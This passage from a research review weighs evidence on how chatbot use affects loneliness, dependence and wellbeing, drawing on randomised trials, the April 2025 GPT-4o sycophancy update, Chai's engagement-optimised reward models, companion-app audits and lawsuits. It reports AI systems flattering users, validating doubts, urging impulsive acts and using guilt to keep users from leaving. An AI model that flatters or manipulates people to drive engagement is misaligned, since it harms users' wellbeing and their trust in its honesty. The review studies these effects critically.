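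In an earlier version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues adjusted their results for the time each person spent with the chatbot. After this adjustment, people in both voice groups ended the trial less lonely and less dependent than people in the text group, and with less problematic use. People who had personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

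Adjusting for time spent can create a difference that the assigned mode did not cause. Suppose an engaging voice leads people with a mild interest in chatting to use it for 15 minutes a day, while only lonely people use text for that long. Adjusting for time then compares mildly interested voice users with lonely text users, so voice will seem to protect against loneliness even if it has no effect. The mode may well have influenced time spent in this trial, because the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users.

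The comparison between the two voices is this trial's closest test of a trait that raters might reward. By an automated count, the engaging voice gave more emotional cues than the neutral one, but users did not necessarily respond with more of their own. Text replies contained even more of these cues than the engaging voice, so comparing text with voice does not test a colder AI against a warmer one. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference of at least 0.2 standard deviations, but could have missed a smaller one. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study, which could bias even the randomised comparisons if different kinds of people dropped out of different groups.

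### Why heavy use is weaker evidence

The trial is better known for finding that, whatever their assigned condition, people who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, socialised less, and reported more problematic use. The association was small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) note in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the coefficients ranged from 0.03 to −0.06. Dependence rose and socialising fell most clearly among the heaviest users.

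Heavy use may have caused these outcomes, but lonely people may also talk to a chatbot for longer. A bereavement or a lost job during the month could increase both loneliness and use, and adjusting for first-day scores cannot remove the influence of an event in the third week. The randomised comparisons avoid this problem because participants' circumstances could not influence whether they were given text or voice. The MIT Media Lab's summary, *OpenAI MIT research collaboration: affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, acknowledges that the design cannot establish causation for duration of use or for personal factors such as seeing the AI as a friend.

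Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Because every group used AI, the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

### Personal advice, two to three weeks on

A single conversation can also have later effects if people act on what the AI tells them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had a representative UK sample of 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95% returned for a follow-up two to three weeks later.

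Participants chose health, careers or relationships, and the researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight of these, participants discussed a problem in their chosen area with GPT-4o. These eight differed in whether GPT-4o had instructions that stressed safety, whether it had instructions to give actionable advice, and whether it had access to the person's background and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, a control, participants talked to GPT-4o about their hobbies.

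At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice conditions said they had followed the advice. Personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Even among people with the most serious problems, 62% reported following the advice, and people were not detectably more cautious when the advice was more consequential or harder to reverse. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

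Acting on the advice did not make people happier than chatting about hobbies did. Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a wellbeing measure that combined several questionnaires (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), apparently because talking about a hobby had cheered people up. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04), and both groups had roughly returned to their starting scores. In every condition, about 6–8% of participants had crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety.

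Personalised advice led to slightly higher wellbeing at the follow-up than unpersonalised advice, by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08), but not to higher wellbeing than a talk about hobbies.

People who followed the advice felt better afterwards than people who did not, but the same was true in the group given hobby suggestions. In both groups, those who had followed the advice also gave ratings about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had made them feel better. Perhaps people who are ready to make a change both follow advice and feel better. If so, a developer who collected such ratings weeks later might learn more about which users were motivated than about which advice was good.

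The trial cannot show how much damage bad advice would do, because a second model checked GPT-4o's replies and had potentially harmful ones regenerated before anyone saw them. Without this check, though, only 22 participants would have received one. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the AI flattered them more, but the researchers did not vary flattery, and their overall measure of sycophancy had no clear link with following advice. People also don't accept all advice. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that the AI justified badly.

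Both groups in Luettgau and colleagues' trial talked to the same AI, so the trial cannot show whether they would have done better to ask a friend.

### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano did include a group without AI. They randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent in time-stamped screenshots as proof. The study was completed by 155 of them, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

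Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, scores on a social health questionnaire, or how much people thought their daily task had helped or harmed their relationships. With groups of this size, each estimate has a margin of error of about a third of a standard deviation, so moderate effects in either direction are still possible.

After one week, the Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect than the word-game group, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks, but by day 21 there was no significant difference. Participants were asked whether they wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now". A higher score might mean that Replika made people more sociable, or that it left them feeling a lack of company.

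People who saw Replika as more human also believed it had helped their relationships more (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71), but seeing it as human was not significantly related to their social health scores. People who began the study lonelier, with more mental health problems, or with lower self-esteem did not report a greater social impact than others, though this more vulnerable group had only 31 people.

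The researchers also tested whether the chatbot was habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who replied said they had continued to use it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. This counts against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for most people who try them. But these participants had not sought out a companion, the games were already very popular, and continued use alone does not establish dependence.

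Guingrich and Graziano describe another randomised trial, by Chandra and others (2025), in which 89 people used a general chatbot in a social and emotional way for five weeks while 60 carried on as normal. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to like spending time with other people more.

### Satisfaction and wellbeing among 52 users

A Princeton senior thesis, *Confiding in AI* (2026), reanalysed 36,027 conversation turns from 52 of the Replika users. It found no correlation between how much users liked the chatbot and their wellbeing. Users who expressed more distress and more negative thoughts about themselves tended to like Replika more, as did those who treated it as a closer companion. Largely different signs of distress were associated with worsening loneliness, self-esteem and social health.

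A sample of 52 people is too small to establish that satisfaction is unrelated to wellbeing. Even if the true correlation is zero, a sample of that size will often give a correlation as large as 0.2 in either direction by chance. The study also has only about a 30% chance of finding a true correlation of 0.2 statistically significant. If satisfaction and wellbeing are unrelated, training on satisfaction might do nothing for wellbeing, but the null result is also compatible with satisfaction being a modestly useful guide to wellbeing or a modestly misleading one.

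The more specific findings are also uncertain. The thesis used 44 codes for what users and the chatbot wrote, and testing that many codes against a single outcome would produce about two significant correlations by chance if none were real. The analysis could include only people who had agreed to share their chats, and they may differ from the other participants.

Even a larger sample would not directly test the covariance rule, which concerns different replies to the same prompt, because the thesis compares different people in different conversations.

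The thesis also tested an automatic evaluation based on OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. On 32 Replika replies from days when users had disclosed a crisis, it reliably caught failures to respond properly to the crisis, but it was inconsistent on less acute distress and almost never flagged sycophancy. Like other checks on single replies, it may miss harm that builds up over many replies.

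### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days (306 people) or one day (319 people). Trials that introduce a chatbot show how it affects new users, while this one tested the effect of stopping. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

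The effects below are differences between the groups in how much people changed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Daily time socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Daily time working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
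| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The fall in loneliness during the two weeks was small, and the Replika trial had far too few people to detect a change of that size. Time spent socialising was not significantly higher over the two weeks as a whole, but the gap between the groups widened over time. Mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly during the two weeks or afterwards.

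Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI replaces small exchanges that people would otherwise have while getting things done. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. But in written answers about their social lives, only 7.7% of the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked an AI, while 41.5% described an improvement and 42.3% described little or no change. Others thought they had simply had more free time or fewer distractions.

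Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or 14, and those who expected a digital break to be good for them may have reported that it was. The 14-day group could also earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the control group. More of the control group dropped out before the final survey (26% against 14%), though an analysis that corrected for this gave similar estimates.

The lasting fall in loneliness is harder to explain. About 71% of participants answered the later survey, and the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the difference in recorded use was not significant. Loneliness may have stayed lower because people kept up the social contacts they made during the break or came to see themselves differently.

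In this trial, people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from stopping (p = 0.021), but daily time spent with AI made no difference to the benefit (p = 0.965). This casts some doubt on the simplest explanation for the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT–OpenAI trial. If hours with a chatbot make people lonely, the heaviest users should benefit most from stopping. This is not a strong test, because daily time was self-reported and the trial excluded very light users.

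Even with these weaknesses, the abstention trial is the best evidence among these studies that ordinary use of AI can leave people lonelier. It is much weaker evidence about preference tuning, because an assistant that gives a good recipe removes a reason to phone a parent whether it learned from raters' choices, example replies or an automatic checker. Preference tuning could add to the effect by making the assistant more useful or pleasant to consult. But the loneliness would then be a side effect of helpfulness, and a developer could not remove it just by making the assistant less flattering or less friendly.

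### Chatbots designed to improve wellbeing

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, found benefits from Sunnie, a chatbot in the Flourish app. The app asks users how they feel, talks with them about it and suggests an activity, such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students on three American campuses either to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list.

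By week six, students with the app reported more positive emotion than those without it (d = 0.33, p = 0.002). Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster with the app (p = 0.038). The app group also gained in belonging and resilience, while mindfulness and general flourishing declined only in the control group. Negative emotion, depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

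Most of the trends over time had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, so each alone is weak evidence. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third advises it and owns shares in it. The students on the waiting list had no substitute activity, so some of the benefit may have come from the attention or from expecting to feel better.

ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in *JAMA Network Open* in which distressed university students who used a conversational AI platform for 12 weeks had lower anxiety scores than students in face-to-face group therapy. Those who felt a stronger working bond with the AI used it more, and this was indirectly linked to improvement, so a bond with an AI can evidently accompany good outcomes as well as bad ones.

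Sunnie's designers meant it to steer people towards others, whereas a general assistant may remove reasons to contact them, so people could benefit both from using Sunnie and from giving up ChatGPT. But supportive design is not enough by itself. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or writing short journal entries. They had based the chatbot, Sam, on research into relationships, but texting it did not bring the same psychological benefits as texting a randomly chosen first-year student.

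Sunnie suggested things to do away from the screen, which may matter more than how supportive a chatbot is in conversation, but the trials differ in too many other ways to show whether it does. Sam's users had two weeks rather than six, and they were compared with people who corresponded with a human rather than people on a waiting list. Guingrich and Graziano gave their control group a pleasant daily activity, which is a more demanding comparison than no activity. To isolate the effect of design, researchers would have to randomly assign people to Sunnie or an ordinary assistant, with the same schedule and outcome measures.

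### The steps these trials test

None of these trials compared models tuned on different ratings, so none tested step 2, the claim that tuning strengthens the trait. Most compared AI with something else, which only loosely tests step 3, the claim that the trait worsens later outcomes.

| Trial | Comparison | Step tested |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, assigned conditions | Engaging voice, neutral voice or text; three kinds of topic | Step 3, for an engaging voice |
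| Fang and colleagues, time spent | Heavier and lighter users, not randomised | None; shows only that use and outcomes are linked |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or a talk about hobbies; advice with or without personal information | Step 3, for personalised advice |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Step 3 loosely: a whole product, not one trait |
| *Confiding in AI* | Users who liked Replika more or less, not randomised | None directly; bears on whether ratings track wellbeing |
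| Zhao and colleagues | Fourteen days or one day without AI | Step 3 loosely: all AI use, not one trait |
| Cachia and colleagues | Sunnie or a waiting list | Step 3 loosely: a whole product, not one trait |
| ReachMD, reporting the 12-week trial | AI platform or group therapy | Step 3 loosely: AI against human-led care |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | Supportive chatbot, human peer or journal | Step 3 loosely: AI against human contact or writing |

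## Deployed products, panel studies and case reports

The trials lasting weeks measured how AI affected people, but none of them varied the ratings used to train the model. Two developers have supplied some of the missing evidence by publishing accounts of how user feedback shaped a product already in use. For most other products, outsiders know something about how users fared but almost nothing about how the model was trained.

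### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

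OpenAI trains such updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which uses several reward signals to score each reply for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

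An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it one point above. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the flattering reply ends up 0.4 points behind. If the primary signal's weight drops to 45%, the flattering reply ends up 0.1 points ahead. Training then encourages flattery, even though the primary signal penalises it as much as before.

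### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, asks experienced staff to chat with the model, checks its safety, and gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test. The April update generally did well in the automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the staff testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and it did not yet include the company's ongoing research on emotional reliance.

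OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the users' approval. It went with the users, and later called this "the wrong call".

User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was poorly suited to detecting a fault that users enjoyed. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

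OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes add more judgments before a release, but none of them involves following users to see how they fare.

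The episode is the best-documented case of a developer linking its users' ratings to sycophancy in a popular product, so it supports the first two steps of the claim. The link is still uncertain because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report comparing the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

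Thumbs ratings are also not preference comparisons. OpenAI does not describe its primary reward signal, but if that signal came from a reward model trained on comparisons, then comparisons had been restraining the sycophancy.

The third step is missing. People had the update for about five days at most, and OpenAI mentions risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health but reports no measurements of either.

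### Companion chatbots that select for engagement

Chai is an app whose millions of daily users talk to chatbots designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues aimed to make these chatbots more engaging, which they consider the critical goal for a social chatbot.

They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. They then trained a smaller language model, GPT-2, as a reward model. Instead of paying people to compare replies, they took millions of replies from the app's records and labelled each one by how the user had responded:

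- The continuation label was 1 if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two, and 0 if the conversation ended first.
- The retry label was 0 if the user asked the chatbot to generate a different reply, and 1 otherwise.
- The star label was 1 if the user gave the reply enough stars out of four. The app asked for stars on 5% of replies.

For each user message, the chatbot generated four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's parameters did not change, so this was best-of-N selection rather than reinforcement learning. But selection shifts what users read in the same direction as tuning on the same scores would.

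The researchers tested the reward models on randomly assigned groups of users. A reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels made the average conversation 51% longer than with no reward model, and the largest gain the paper reports is 70%. In a thirty-day experiment, separate groups of new users got one of three reward models or none. The table shows changes relative to the group without a reward model.

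| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

If 10% of people with the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30% gain would raise that to 13%.

Selecting replies by the retry label barely lengthened conversations, but it increased retention about twice as much as selecting by the continuation label did. If the margins are standard errors, the gap between the two is about two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. The retry result is relevant here because asking for another reply is an immediate judgment of a single reply, much like a thumbs-down, and selecting replies by that judgment changed users' behaviour a month later. Few other experiments show an immediate signal affecting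 any later behaviour in a deployed product.

Returning to a chatbot is not harmful in itself, however, and people may have returned because the replies were better written or more fun. Irvine and colleagues did not measure loneliness, mood, dependence or any other aspect of wellbeing, so their results cannot distinguish a chatbot that benefits people from one they struggle to give up.

Explicit ratings were a weaker guide to engagement than users' behaviour. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5), while one that predicted three or more stars increased it by 9.8%. Since 84% of ratings were four stars, avoiding poor replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones.

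Engagement also depended on factors other than the reward model. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. Without a reward model, a version of GPT-J that other developers had fine-tuned on different data produced conversations 16% longer than Chai's own version. Longer conversations with a companion may therefore result from its speed or from the examples it was trained to imitate.

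### How an engagement reward differs from a comparison

A preference comparison records the judgment of someone who has read two replies. An engagement label records what a user did after one reply, whether or not they judged it. If continuing the conversation counts as success, a reply can succeed because the user wrote back "that's wrong", and a very useful reply can count as a failure because the user got what they needed and left.

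For the student with the mechanics problem, training on rater preferences and training on conversation length could reward different responses. A rater who picks the full solution trains the model to give full solutions. But a full solution may end the conversation, whereas a hint invites an answer, so a reward model trained on continuation might well score the hint higher. It might also keep scoring hints higher after the student has understood the problem.

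Comparisons also have a statistical advantage over engagement labels, which come from different people in different conversations. In a comparison, the same person judges two replies to the same prompt, so that person's mood or circumstances cannot explain why one beat the other. With engagement labels, if lonely users talk about their feelings, receive affectionate replies, and would have kept talking whatever they received, a reward model could wrongly learn that affection keeps people talking. Irvine and colleagues gave their reward model the preceding part of the conversation, which reduces this error but cannot remove it, because the text does not reveal everything about a user.

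The continuation label covered only the next message or two, so it did not reward replies for bringing a user back the following week. But when a reward model lengthened conversations more than the previous best one, the researchers tested it for thirty-day retention, which they describe as the measure that companies typically try to optimise. Choosing between reward models in this way reintroduces a long-term objective and, like any reward for retention, risks favouring dependence.

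Many consumer apps earn money from engagement, so this risk extends well beyond one company. Harvard University describes an audit of five major companion platforms. When users signalled that they were about to leave, all five used what Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School calls "emotional manipulation tactics", such as making them feel guilty.

A model could learn such behaviour from continuation labels, which mark the last reply before a user leaves as a failure. It could also pick it up from dramatic farewells in fiction, or a company could write it into a character's instructions. The behaviour looks the same in each case, so an audit of the finished product cannot identify the cause.

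### A year of turning to chatbots for company

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. A panel can show which change came first. Loneliness should predict a later rise in chatbot use if lonely people choose chatbots, and use should predict a later rise in loneliness if chatbots make people lonelier.

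The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but their use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) combines these effects into a possible vicious circle, in which lonely people seek out chatbots and become lonelier. The researchers suggest the same, but warn against strong conclusions because their analyses were exploratory. The circle requires both effects, and the broader measure supports only one. A single question has more random error than a long questionnaire, although it may also pick up a real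 change sooner.

Even when people use a chatbot before they become lonely, the chatbot may not be the cause. A failing marriage, for example, could lead someone to a chatbot first and make them lonely later.

The emotional isolation result is in the same direction as the small fall in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks, although few of them had been using it for company. Neither study can link the effect to preference tuning. The panel recorded how much people used chatbots socially, and a chatbot's persona, memory or constant availability could affect loneliness regardless of which ratings shaped its replies.

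### Self-disclosure on Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the United States, 237 of whom also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

Only 11.8% of users named companionship as their main purpose, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbot. Those who named companionship had lower wellbeing than others who used the service just as intensively (coefficient −0.48, 95% interval −0.70 to −0.25). The wellbeing measure covered life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

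More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing overall. Greater willingness to share personal information with the chatbot was too, though this association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Both associations differed for people who mainly wanted companionship. Adding up the study's coefficients gives the following figures for how wellbeing changed as each kind of use increased.

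| | Mainly for companionship | Mainly for something else |
|---|---|---|
| More intensive use | −0.01 | +0.30 |
| More self-disclosure | −0.30 | +0.08 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the association between companionship and lower wellbeing is stronger among intensive users. Their table shows that this is because people who wanted companionship had about the same wellbeing however much they used the service, while other users had higher wellbeing the more they used it. The result for self-disclosure is more worrying, because companionship users who disclosed more had lower wellbeing than those who disclosed less.

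Both patterns are based on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead classified users by how they described their chatbots, neither pattern was significant.

Distress could also lead to disclosure. Among conversations with high self-disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. People in a crisis have more to confide, and they would have low wellbeing even if confiding in a chatbot had no effect on them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people with lower wellbeing may be more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. A one-time survey can't separate these explanations, so the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) claims more than the data support.

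Users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. The number of close friends and relatives was much more strongly associated with wellbeing (+0.49) than with companionship use. In an analysis that controlled for this number but not for intensity of use, companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing (coefficient −0.22, p = 0.046). Companionship use also did not detectably change the link between having few close friends and relatives and low wellbeing, so these users did not seem to be making up for missing friends.

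Two of the researchers offered further explanations to Stanford University (2026). They said a chatbot cannot share anything of its own in return and may respond badly to an emotional conversation. AI companions are also "designed to promote engagement," Zhao said. This last explanation may be true, but the survey could not test it because everyone in the study used the same service. Differences in how companies train their chatbots therefore cannot explain why some users were worse off than others.

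### What counts as addiction

The review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* that found no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction covered 12 studies of physical robots, scripted chatbots and newer systems based on language models. Dolan reports that ten were peer-reviewed and two were preprints. A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo interpreted the studies one by one instead of pooling their results. They do not claim to have found every relevant study, and they had to check each source again because the records of their original search had not survived.

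The review's conclusion is about what its 12 studies measured. One of the studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% were lonely and 90% felt at least moderate support from the chatbot. We can't tell from those answers whether the students could have stopped using it, or whether it was crowding out the rest of their lives. The review therefore leaves open whether some users are addicted. It suggests that people's involvement with social AI varies widely and does not follow a single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

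Some users describe themselves as addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, sorted such accounts into escapist role-play, companionship, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which people keep seeking information. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that the habit was affecting people's daily lives and that the researchers partly blame chatbot design. The researchers emphasise that a chatbot can grant almost any request immediately and with little effort. That appeal comes mostly from the technology's capabilities, so it would remain if developers stopped training on ratings.

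Self-descriptions show that the experience exists but not how common it is. Questionnaires could measure that, but their thresholds for dependence or attachment are often low. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of about 1,000 users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. A scale that classes three-quarters of users as dependent probably counts much ordinary use as dependence. Another review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research that treats a feeling of "incompleteness" without AI as a sign of emotional attachment, but a programmer with no such attachment might feel much the same when the assistant goes offline in the middle of a task.

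### When a companion changes

Users sometimes lose a chatbot they are attached to when the company changes it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues studied two such changes in 54,861 Reddit posts. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about minors. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's existing model with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

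The researchers compared the 30 days before each change with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Some users wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

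These figures come from the wording of posts, not from clinical assessments. People who post on such forums are probably heavier users than most, and an update may draw upset users to the forum without affecting how the typical user feels. Some of the anger may also have been about losing a feature that people had paid for. De Freitas does not know how much the reactions reflect the apps' design and how much they reflect the users, who may, for instance, have fewer offline friends.

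The review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger on the Replika forum to withdrawal, but notes that they may not be a diagnosable condition. Users would also be expected to feel distress at losing a chatbot that had been doing them good. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. On this view, the danger is that a company can suddenly take that support away.

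The ChatGPT posts suggest that if ratings make a model warmer or more flattering and the developer later reverses this, the reversal may hurt the users who had grown most attached. The users who posted can't have been mourning the April 2025 update, though, because OpenAI had withdrawn it more than three months earlier.

### Clinical reports and lawsuits

Psychiatrists have also described patients who became unwell during intensive chatbot use. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, Treuer and Incze (2026) suggest that such use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. Someone who is becoming psychotic may turn to a chatbot because of the illness, and a single case seldom shows whether the illness or the heavy chatbot use came first.

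Cause is also hard to establish in the most serious cases, which have led to lawsuits. Several families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with one teenager's family, but a settlement does not establish what caused a death.

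The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. It had struggled to earn revenue and also faced the lawsuits (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Bankruptcy in the United States normally pauses lawsuits against a company, which makes a trial of the remaining claims less likely. NewsRadio WFLA reported that, at the time of the filing, the company planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million.

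OpenAI faces a growing number of cases, including suits that the attorneys general of eight states filed on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states coordinated the suits, use the same lawyers, and filed complaints with long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent investigations.

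Private plaintiffs have made similar claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of them, announced three suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) reports that a mother sued OpenAI earlier in the year, alleging that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide.

These remain allegations. In early December 2026, the states' suits were less than two months old, too recent to have gone to trial. The lawsuits also cannot show how often ChatGPT contributes to such deaths. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Among that many people, some will use it shortly before they harm themselves even if it has no influence on them. A verdict against the company would not necessarily mean that preference tuning was at fault,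 because a chatbot's design includes its memory, persona, age checks and response to a crisis as well as its training.

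## Ways to bring later outcomes into training

A developer can learn how a model affects people by randomly assigning users to one of two versions and testing them months later. This is slow and requires many people, so researchers have proposed easier substitutes, which range from asking users for a second rating to writing down how a good assistant should behave.

### The cost of measuring outcomes directly

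Suppose one model leaves its users 0.05 standard deviations lonelier than another. That is half the effect Zhao and colleagues estimated for two weeks without any AI, and a change in a model's style would probably matter less than having no AI at all. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs to detect such a difference:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

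| Difference between models (d) | Shift for an average person | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50th to 58th percentile | 390 |
| 0.10 | 50th to 54th percentile | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 50th to 52nd percentile | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 50th to 51st percentile | 39,000 |

Detecting a difference of 0.05 in loneliness between users of two models takes about 12,600 people. Measuring loneliness at the start as well as the end reduces that number. If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, about 6,400 people (3,200 per group) are enough, though dropouts raise the number needed.

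Large companies have enough users for this. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. But typical experiments last three days to three months and mostly rely on behaviour that software logs automatically, such as clicks and return visits. Companies would need questionnaires to measure loneliness and tests to measure unaided skill, and the people who agree to take them may differ from those who don't.

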